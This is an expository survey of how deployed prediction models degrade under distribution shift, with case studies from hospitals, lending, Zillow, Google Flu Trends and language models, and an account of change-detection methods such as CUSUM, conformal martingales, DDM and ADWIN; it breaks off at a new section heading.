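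## Deployed systems that met conditions outside their data

Case reports about deployed models mostly describe failures, so studies that follow many models are a better guide to how often models decay. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four common types of model with 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it after a random delay.

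Models degraded with age in 91 percent of the 128 pairs. Some got worse gradually, and others stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. In a few pairs, the typical error barely changed but the errors became more variable. On the Basel data, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a linear regression stayed accurate for several. The paper sets no minimum size for a decline to count as degradation, so the 91 percent figure doesn't measure how serious the declines were.

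A fixed model's average error doesn't keep growing on a stationary process, so something must have changed in the data in which Vela and colleagues found models ageing. It may have been the link between inputs and outcome, which a plot of the outcome alone would not show. Their conclusion that ageing is separate from drift, reached after they left out datasets with abrupt changes, is therefore hard to accept as stated. Seasons explain part of the pattern. A network trained on only three months of weather had errors that rose and fell over the year because its training data lacked the other seasons, and those errors peaked higher than those of a network trained on a full year.

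### Rankings last longer than probabilities

A model can still rank cases correctly after its predicted probabilities have become wrong. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the score that fell for the online retailer's model. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, while the models stayed unchanged. In the table, a calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, so high risks are overestimated and low risks are underestimated.

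| System | AUROC in validation | First six months | Later | Slope in validation | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the AUROC of the first two systems fell by only 0.01, which a hospital could easily miss, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. Worsening calibration was much more strongly associated with missing inputs, such as laboratory values that had not arrived when the model ran, than with changes in patient demographics. These are associations in four anonymized systems. Some decline is also likely whenever hospitals deploy only models that scored well in validation, because some of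 those scores were lucky. But luck would not explain why performance kept falling after the first six months.

A model of hospital admissions in Western Australia held up better, at least in ranking patients by their likelihood of admission. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained it on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged on visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, compared with 0.860 in the training period. One possible reason is that the inputs included the triage nurse's urgency rating, and a nurse can recognize a very sick patient even if the disease is new.

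The probabilities did worse. When the team added them up to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, the forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, or about 12 percent of admissions. Retraining every six months cut the average error to 4.0 beds. The worst quarter was in early 2022, during the state's first major Covid-19 wave.

Two other health models could still rank people by risk after longer gaps. In Hong Kong, a model of deaths in intensive care trained on 2008 admissions had an AUROC of 0.852 on patients from 2018, according to *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*. Training on 2017 admissions gave 0.878. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss on American survey data. Its AUROC fell only from 0.864 in 2016 to 0.850 in 2024, but by then it predicted 27 percent more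 cases than occurred. If the mortgage lender's model declined in the same way, it would still rank applicants well, but interest rates and reserves based on its probabilities would be wrong.

### Credit and fraud

A model's ranking of borrowers by risk can also fail in a new regime. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) compared several models that predicted mortgage defaults a year ahead, for every year from 2008 to 2022. Their AUROCs were fairly high in every year before the pandemic, fell considerably for all of them in 2020 and then rose again.

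Fraud detectors face people who deliberately change their methods. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the average precision of several detectors fell by 45 to 49 percent over four successive periods. Retrained versions did better but also declined. The steepest drop came as the fraud rate fell from 3.49 to 3.13 percent. Rarer fraud lowers precision even if the detector works as before, but a change of that size would lower it by only about a tenth.

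In other cases, a change in the base rate accounts for more of the drop in measured performance. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports an average precision of 0.881 in the first month of testing and 0.777 over the full year. Over the same periods, the share of claims denied fell from 45 to 33 percent. The AUROC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

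The choice of model also affects how fast performance decays. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) found that, on one set of card transactions, AUROC on later data fell by 0.002 for a method based on decision trees and by 0.063 for a neural network that processes transactions in sequence.

Models may not need constant retraining. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans to compare yearly retraining with updates made only when the data or the model's performance had changed enough. Selective updating cut the cost by about 73 percent, with a modest loss in ranking accuracy. However, they assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, and chose the update thresholds after seeing the whole period.

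### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after Covid-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first case to 21 percent three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients by then. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

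One explanation is that hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which left a sicker group of patients, but this accounts for only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts a day would have come from 14 percent of the remaining patients. The other 410 must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or whose illness produced higher scores.

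Many of those alerts may have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis caused by the virus in 28 percent of Covid-positive hospital stays in Massachusetts. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their count shows a heavier workload but not that the model had become worse. They add that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment.

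Frequent false alerts can also occur without drift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that a model with a good AUROC of 0.86 still produced six false alerts for every true one, because only 3.3 percent of hospital stays involved sepsis.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to resell them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. The programme lost about $304 million that quarter, or about $31,000 per home bought, because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow closed the programme and cut a quarter of its staff. Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

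Zillow's home-buying programme had operated for only about two years before the pandemic, so its own records covered little besides an ordinary market. Zillow found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. An error in the market forecast affects every unsold home at once, so buying more homes does not average it out.

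The losses don't prove that the market had moved outside the range of the model's training data. A buyer can lose money with forecasts that are right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5 percent too high and half are 5 percent too low. If 60 percent of owners accept the high offers and 20 percent accept the low ones, three quarters of the homes it buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5 percent on average. A company that wants to grow quickly also has a reason to bid high, and the resulting losses would look much like those caused by forecasting errors.

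Operational problems also contributed. Two weeks before the closure, Zillow had paused buying homes because of a renovation backlog, which it blamed on shortages of labour and supplies, according to Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*. Slower repairs delay resale, so the price forecast has to reach further ahead.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google began publishing estimates of how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. The estimates took about a day to appear, while official figures took a week or two. Google's model used 45 search terms, chosen from 50 million because their past frequency best matched the official figures, and its training data contained only seasonal flu.

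In spring 2009 a new flu virus spread outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) calculates that Google Flu Trends registered only 3 percent of the excess illness in the official national data. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and government researchers, suggests that this happened because nearly half of the searches in the model concerned complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, which people searched for less than expected during the pandemic.

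Google refitted the model in September 2009, and its correlation with official figures for the first wave rose from 0.29 to 0.95. This is weak evidence that refitting fixed the model, because the new training data included that wave. In a fairer test that autumn, the updated model registered 74 percent of the excess illness.

The updated model then failed in the opposite direction, estimating 2.7 times the actual excess in the 2012–13 season. Its weekly estimates still explained 90 percent of the variation in the official data. As with the clinical models, the ranking was roughly correct even though the magnitudes were wrong.

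News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes at least part of the failure to changes Google made to its search engine, which altered what people typed. It also criticizes the engineers' decision to leave earlier official reports out of the model. This design flaw was avoidable, because official figures arrived within two weeks and Google could have added the latest known error to each new estimate, as in an intercept correction. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

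### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date, so information about later events has to come from users or search tools. *LLMLagBench* (2025) scored models' answers to questions about dated events from 0 to 2. The average score for a small version of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for events after January 2024. The model declined to answer only 12.6 percent of the later questions, so most of its answers were wrong. A larger version declined to answer 46.1 percent.

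Judging whether a claim is true can be easier than recalling an event. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o judged 72.6 percent of claims correctly before its cutoff and 80.5 percent after it. The paper suggests that developers may have kept adjusting the model with human feedback. The later claims may also have been easier to judge from general knowledge. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model to judge invented claims about events after its cutoff and give its grounds. Of the 240 false claims in the final set, the model cited general knowledge for 122 and said it had no reliable basis for 108. Its explanations may not reflect how it reached its answers, but many false claims resemble familiar conspiracy theories.

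A chatbot that rejects whatever sounds implausible handles invented claims well, but it also rejects true reports of surprising events. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine Wired asked about it hours later, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that the claim came from misinformation, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). Claude and Google's system did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Because the test covered a single news event, it can't show how often such denials occur.

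A flat denial was unjustified even without a search. Suppose the training data implied a chance of one in 1,000 that the capture would happen in the 16 months after the cutoff. People are far more likely to ask about an event if it has happened. If they are 500 times as likely to ask, the question raises the probability to about one third.

Search can supply the missing facts, but only if the system uses it. Two days after the raid, CJR put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. CJR therefore puts more blame on the software that decides when to search than on the training cutoff. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which may have reduced the computing power used to answer it.

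Models can also misjudge the news they find. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes improved language models' forecasts and sometimes made them worse, as when a model relied too heavily on a rumour. *LiveFact* (2026), which tests models on dated claims and evidence, found that leading models often called a fake claim ambiguous when the evidence was enough to reject it. More caution would have prevented ChatGPT's denial, but caution of this kind leaves users without an answer that the evidence supports.

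### Late outcomes and outcomes changed by the system

People rarely write case reports about models that keep working, so the cases above can't show how common failure is. Larger studies also have selection problems. Kopanitsa excluded systems that hospitals retrained during the study, and the performance of these systems may have declined less. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, reports that the evidence for automatic retraining comes largely from past or simulated data, with little from live use.

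A model's failure is harder to notice when outcomes arrive late. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, outcomes took from a day to eight weeks to arrive. In payment systems, complete labels take 120 to 180 days, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), and a mortgage can take years to default.

A new regime can be missing from the training data because its outcomes take time to observe. The retailer in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* needed a full year to learn whether a customer had left, but it built its model eleven months after its large promotion began. It therefore had customers from the new regime but could not yet train on them.

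A system's own decisions can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early treatment prevents half of those cases, only 20 percent of the alerts appear correct instead of 40 percent. Acting on predictions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Kopanitsa's ward system predicted transfers to intensive care, and staff saw its scores, so a high score could prompt a transfer that would not otherwise have happened.

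One way around this is to test a model silently, without letting anyone act on its predictions. *From prediction to practice* describes such a test of a model that predicted missed MRI appointments. Over 13 months, the model's AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation, as the mix of appointments changed. A hospital would find it harder to justify a silent test for sepsis, because staff would not see warnings that might save a patient's life.

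## Detecting a change

Change detectors are meant to automate the kind of warning that nurses in Michigan gave about the sepsis alerts. A detector takes a stream of numbers, such as a model's errors or the values of its inputs, and raises an alarm when recent numbers differ too much from earlier ones. Chance alone sometimes produces a run of unusual numbers, so a sensitive detector raises false alarms. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it triggers.

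### CUSUM and the length of the delay

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, in 1954. It uses two distributions, p₀ for the data before the change and p₁ for the data after it. For each observation x, it calculates ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), which is positive if x is more probable under the new distribution. It adds these values to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

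Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)))

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. Without the resets, S would fall far below zero during a long period without a change, so it would take longer to reach the threshold after one occurred.

Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises from 0 to 1. Each observation x adds x − 0.5 to the total. This amount averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it, so the total stays near zero until the change and then climbs by about 0.5 per observation.

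The average climb after the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different the new distribution is from the old one. It is the average of ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) when x comes from p₁, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. For a normal distribution whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, it equals δ²/2. If A is the average number of observations between false alarms, a threshold of ln A is high enough to guarantee it. Dividing the threshold by the average climb gives

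delay ≈ ln A / KL divergence

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that no detector in its setting can beat this rate as false alarms become very rare.

With one false alarm per 1,000 observations, ln A is 6.9. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 14 observations to detect, and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 220. These figures are rough, because a threshold below ln A is usually enough to keep false alarms that rare. A finer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives about 10 and 83 observations. A lender with monthly data would need about a year to detect the larger shift and roughly seven to 18 years to detect the smaller one.

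Under the simple formula, reducing false alarms from one in 1,000 observations to one in a million only doubles the detection delay, but halving the size of the shift quadruples it.

CUSUM also requires the analyst to specify the new distribution, which nobody knows for an unobserved state. A wrong guess can make the change hard to detect. If the analyst specifies a shift of one standard deviation and the true shift is 0.4, each observation adds −0.1 on average, and the total keeps falling back to zero.

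### Betting against unchanged data

Conformal test martingales can detect a change without the analyst knowing the data's distribution before or after it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

Each observation gets a score for how strange it is, such as the gap between the predicted and actual outcome. Its p-value is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

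An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each p-value before it appears. One bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. The average multiplier is 1 when nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect a profit. If strange observations become common, so do small p-values, and the gambler's wealth grows. Nine p-values of 0.05 in a row would turn $1 into more than $28.

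The wealth is called a martingale because, when the data have not changed, its expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. An alarm set at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. This is a stronger guarantee than an average of 1,000 observations between false alarms, because a detector with that average will eventually raise a false alarm and may do so early.

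The guarantee depends on exchangeability. One year's unemployment resembles the next year's even when the regime is stable, so applying such a test directly to unemployment could raise a false alarm.

### When new data enter the reference set

The standard method ranks each new score among all the scores so far, including those that arrived after the change. Suppose there are 100 old scores, and every score after the change is higher than all of them. The first new score has a p-value below 0.01. By the hundredth new score, half of the scores come from the new regime, and the p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Because the new regime begins to look normal, a change that the gambler doesn't detect quickly may become harder to detect later.

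In 2026, Shaer and colleagues proposed conditional martingales as a remedy, which compare each new score only with a fixed reference set. A fixed set represents the old distribution slightly inaccurately, and a gambler could profit from its errors even if nothing had changed. The method therefore applies a penalty to every bet. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives a simple version in which the penalty depends on the size of the reference set. With 1,000 reference scores and 95 percent confidence, the gambler can expect to profit only if the average p-value differs from one half by more than 0.043. For normally distributed scores, this means the method cannot reliably detect shifts smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations, however long the monitoring lasts. With 100 reference scores, the limit is about half a standard deviation.

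The gambler also tends to lose money during a long quiet period and must win it back after the change. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the median delay of the conditional method grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 quiet observations. Their own method divides the initial dollar among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing but has only a small share of the dollar, perhaps one part in 4,000 after 4,000 quiet observations. That share must grow about 80,000-fold to reach 20 dollars, but since wealth grows exponentially after a change, this takes only about four times as many observations as growing 20-fold. On artificial data and corrupted photographs, the method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations.

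Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also restart the bet at every possible date and combine the results. They show that the older martingales can have delays proportional to the length of the quiet period, or to the square root of A when the analyst controls the average time between false alarms. Their version achieves the logarithmic delay of the formula above without knowing either distribution. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, it detected the latest-occurring changes they tried about 350 times faster than the older method. However, their p-values still include new data in the reference set, so the theory covers changes that come after many old observations.

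WATCH addresses a different weakness, which is that standard martingales raise alarms over harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data that can represent a model of sepsis risk. If patients become somewhat younger, WATCH gives more weight to young patients in the reference data and raises no alarm. If they become much older than those in the training data, reweighting fails and an alarm sounds. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, an alarm also sounds, but a second martingale that uses only patients' ages shows no change, so WATCH attributes the problem to concept drift. An unobserved state often changes both the inputs and their link to the outcome. Both martingales would then react, as they do when only the inputs have moved too far, so the diagnosis could be incomplete.

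### Detectors based on a model's errors

Many detectors used in machine learning monitor how often a classifier is wrong. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, works as follows:

1. After each prediction, it updates the classifier's error rate p and the standard error s of that rate.
2. It remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. When p + s rises above the remembered p plus two of the remembered standard errors, it issues a warning and starts saving new examples.
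4. At three standard errors it declares a drift, and the classifier retrains on the saved examples.

DDM averages over all predictions since its last reset, so it reacts more slowly after a long quiet period. If the error rate jumps from 10 to 30 percent after 1,000 predictions, DDM needs about 100 more to declare a drift. After 10,000 predictions, it needs about 300. A variant called EDDM tracks the distance between successive errors instead of the error rate. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, recommend EDDM over DDM for gradual changes at a moderate pace, but note that noise makes it more prone to false alarms.

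ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent errors, splits it at many different points, and compares the average error before and after each split. If the two averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. To detect a jump of size Δ in the error rate, ADWIN needs a number of new observations proportional to 1/Δ², so a jump half as large takes about four times as many.

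### How detectors scored in 2026

In most real data, nobody knows exactly when the changes happened, so Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues inserted known changes into seven real datasets in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within 500 to 2,500 observations after the change, depending on the dataset. They tuned each of 14 detectors on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

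The table gives F1 scores for sudden changes. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) with recall (the share of changes detected) and has a maximum of 1. SEED and STEPD, like ADWIN and DDM, monitor a classifier's errors. ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs.

| Detector | One label replaced by another | One class made rarer | Inputs reordered | High values of one input removed |
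|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The detector ABCD(X) caught nearly every reordering of the inputs but no change in the labels, which it does not receive. Another detector, GMA, caught at least 97 percent of sudden changes, but 92 to 95 percent of its alarms were false. Most detectors scored lower when the change was gradual.

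Some of the low scores may reflect harmless changes. For example, removing the high values of one input may barely affect a classifier's accuracy, so an error-based detector has little to detect. In other ways the test was easier than real use, because the correct label arrived immediately after each prediction and shuffling the data had removed seasons and trends.

A second benchmark suggests that such rankings are fragile. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows that a detector's performance depends heavily on the classifier whose errors it monitors. On one artificial stream, DDM averaged about 238,000 observations between false alarms with a simple probabilistic classifier and about 1,400 with a decision tree. Of three detectors, it had the best overall score with the probabilistic classifier and the worst with the decision tree.

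Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, using a simple classifier to make the comparison fairer. ADWIN ranked first for detecting changes but was prone to false alarms. DDM and the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. Page–Hinkley's overall score was competitive in this study, but it was among the worst detectors in Cerqueira's benchmark. The two studies used different classifiers, and Iovine and colleagues left every detector at its default settings, so it isn't clear which result would hold in a new application.

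### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the problem is more basic than the choice of detector, because a detector compares samples from two periods and its result depends on where those periods begin and end. In their example, the mean of a series rises in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time units. If the series is split in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 5. Comparing only the first and last few observations gives a difference close to 10, but from a much smaller sample. Neither comparison accurately estimates both the starting and the final distribution.

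They also argue that people can rarely check an alarm, because the true dates of change are unknown. Researchers often judge a detector instead by whether a classifier becomes more accurate when it retrains after each alarm. But frequent retraining can help even when the alarms are wrong, because it keeps the classifier up to date. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) tested this with a detector that raised alarms at random. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes, but also with more false alarms. Komorniczak also cites an earlier study by Albert Bifet, in which retraining at fixed intervals beat every detector tested.

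Gower-Winter and colleagues found something similar on 11 data streams. A random forest retrained at regular intervals on all past data, with no detector, had a median rank of 3 among the methods they tried. The best combinations of a detector and a single simple classifier had a median rank of 9. An adaptive random forest, which contains its own detectors, ranked slightly higher than the retrained forest, at 2. But when the adaptive forest had to wait as long for new labels as the regularly retrained forests did, one of those forests beat it on every stream. On eight of the 11 streams, the best was the forest trained on all past data.

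These results show that a detector may be unnecessary for keeping a classifier accurate. They don't show that detectors fail to find changes, since the paper itself argues that accuracy is a poor measure of detection. Alarms can still save money on retraining, as updating only when needed was much cheaper in Rahman and Tabassum's study of loans. They can also prompt someone to find out what has changed, which a fixed retraining schedule does not do.

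Other work answers parts of the objection. Benchmarks with inserted changes let researchers check whether alarms are correct, though only for artificial changes. Restarted martingales cover every possible start date and limit false alarms without requiring the analyst to choose a window. Their alarm means that the data would be very surprising if nothing had changed, but it doesn't identify what changed or show whether the change matters. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that detection is not pointless, but they want researchers to spend less effort on whether a drift occurred and more on where and how it did.

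### When the classifier adapts before the alarm

If a classifier learns continuously, its error rate may jump after a change and then recover before an error-based detector such as CUSUM reaches its threshold. Suppose the jump adds 0.32 to CUSUM's running total per prediction and the threshold is 25. The total takes about 78 predictions to reach the threshold, so a classifier that recovers within 50 will not trigger the alarm.

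In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested an external drift detector on an adaptive random forest of ten trees. Each tree has its own internal ADWIN detector, and the forest replaces trees that no longer fit. With a CUSUM threshold of 25, the external detector missed every change that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points. It detected 92 percent of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 points, but only 4 percent of those that raised it by 50. The largest changes were among the hardest to detect because the forest adapted to them fastest.

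Replacing trees explained little of the recovery, since ordinary learning in the surviving trees removed 98.6 percent of the excess error. But the replacements did affect whether CUSUM detected a change. With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 33 points, it detected none of 100 changes when the forest worked normally and 49 when the team blocked all replacements.

ADWIN largely avoids this problem because it compares averages and doesn't need a total to build up. On simulated financial data, it detected 1,063 of 1,080 changes while monitoring the adaptive forest, whereas the Page–Hinkley test detected none. Removing the forest's internal detectors raised Page–Hinkley's count to 913 but made the forest about 24 percentage points less accurate after a severe change. A team could perhaps avoid that loss by running a less adaptive copy of the classifier only for monitoring. Lowering the threshold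 is less promising when the classifier already makes many errors. On a stream of insect data with one gradual change, Page–Hinkley raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and seven with a single tree.

A missed alarm does little harm if the classifier has fully recovered and nobody else needs to know about the change. It does more harm if staff also rely on other models or rules from the old regime, because the classifier's recovered accuracy gives them no reason to review those.

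### Why low likelihood is an unreliable alarm

Labels often arrive too late to detect a change from a model's errors. An alternative is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs, and raise an alarm when a new input has a low likelihood under that model. Training raises the likelihood of familiar data, so unfamiliar data should score lower.

However, an image model can give higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to those it was trained on. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of subjects such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The model gives higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its training images, yet none of the images it generates look like house numbers.

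A biased coin shows how both facts can be true. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and a model has learned this exactly. In 100 tosses, the single most probable sequence is all heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 90 heads that together they account for nearly all the probability, while 100 heads turn up only about once in 38,000 attempts. If the coin gets stuck on heads, the likelihood of the data goes up, so an alarm for low likelihood does not go off.

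Sequences with roughly 90 heads form the typical set, the outcomes whose log-likelihood is close to the average. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that house numbers, like the all-heads sequence, have a high likelihood but lie outside the typical set. The effect is strong in data with many dimensions. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent and normally distributed, the density would be highest at the centre, but nearly every sample would lie about 55 standard deviations from it.

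One method is to raise an alarm when the average log-likelihood of a batch of inputs is too far above or below the training average. This detected unfamiliar images in several difficult cases, though results for the same pair of datasets varied greatly between types of model. It also can't detect new data whose likelihood matches that of the training data.

### Dimension, entropy and poor fit

For continuous data such as images, a model's likelihood is a density, and the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why likelihood fails to detect new images when they are simpler than the training images. Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways, so they lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, which takes up very little volume. A model can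 therefore give this surface a very high density and still almost never generate an image from it.

Kamkari and colleagues give the example of a model with two clusters of points in three-dimensional space: a thin sheet representing the training data and a thin thread representing the simpler data. If both are 10,000 times as wide in their long directions as in their short ones, and the model draws only one sample in 1,000 from the thread, the density at the thread's centre is still about ten times that at the sheet's centre. They therefore accept an input as familiar only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high. This test matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same kinds of generative model.

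Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a simpler explanation:

average log-likelihood of new data = −(KL divergence of new data from model) − (entropy of new data)

Entropy measures how varied the data are. For the biased coin, ordinary data have a KL divergence of zero and an entropy of 32.5 nats per 100 tosses, so their average log-likelihood is −32.5. The stuck coin has no entropy and a divergence of 10.5, so its log-likelihood is −10.5. Even a perfect model can therefore give higher likelihoods to new data that vary less. Dividing the likelihood by that of a more general model, or of a standard image-compression program, cancels the entropy term on average. This helps explain why such ratios often work better than the likelihood alone, but they require choosing a suitable model or program for comparison.

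Under either account, poor training could still be part of the cause. Some researchers argue that the models learn mostly local patterns, such as how neighbouring pixels relate, and that photographs of house numbers share these patterns with other photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if photographs of animals and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the animal photographs would give the house numbers a likelihood of zero.

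These explanations are partly compatible, and researchers have not settled on one. Kamkari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet conclusively explained the paradox. Likelihood is still used as a monitoring score, and Liu and colleagues listed it among the common choices in October 2026. Their martingale bets on rises as well as falls in a score, so it could detect a stream of house numbers from their unusually high likelihoods, which an alarm that responds only to low likelihood would miss.

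### An alarm comes after the first occurrence

All these detectors need observations from the new regime. Cerqueira and colleagues note that a detector typically needs a certain amount of data before it can identify a drift accurately. Liu and colleagues prove that some delay is unavoidable when the analyst limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Under that limit, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, even when the distributions before and after it are known.

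Delay is tolerable when the damage builds up slowly. If a change in borrowers' behaviour costs the mortgage lender an extra 0.1 percent of its loan book each month, and detection takes 14 months, the lender loses 1.4 percent before it can respond. A large fall in house prices is easier to detect but does more damage. A fall of 10 percent is so far outside the lender's records that almost any detector would raise an alarm after the first year, but by then the lender has lost 20 percent of its loan book. It can stop making loans on the old terms, but it can't change the loans already made. Methods that widen prediction intervals after a miss also respond too late to prevent the first loss.

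The first observations of a new regime can come from outside the forecaster's own data. Falling house prices abroad might warn the lender, as Italy's Covid-19 cases warned the rest of Europe. But this works only if the new regime reaches someone else first and then spreads slowly enough for others to respond.

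## Forecasts that leave room for a new regime

Since an alarm comes too late for loans already made, the lender could instead use a forecast that gives a new regime some probability in advance. The lender has no past falls to count, so it has to base that probability on an assumption about how new regimes arise or what they look like.

### Drawing the next regime from past ones

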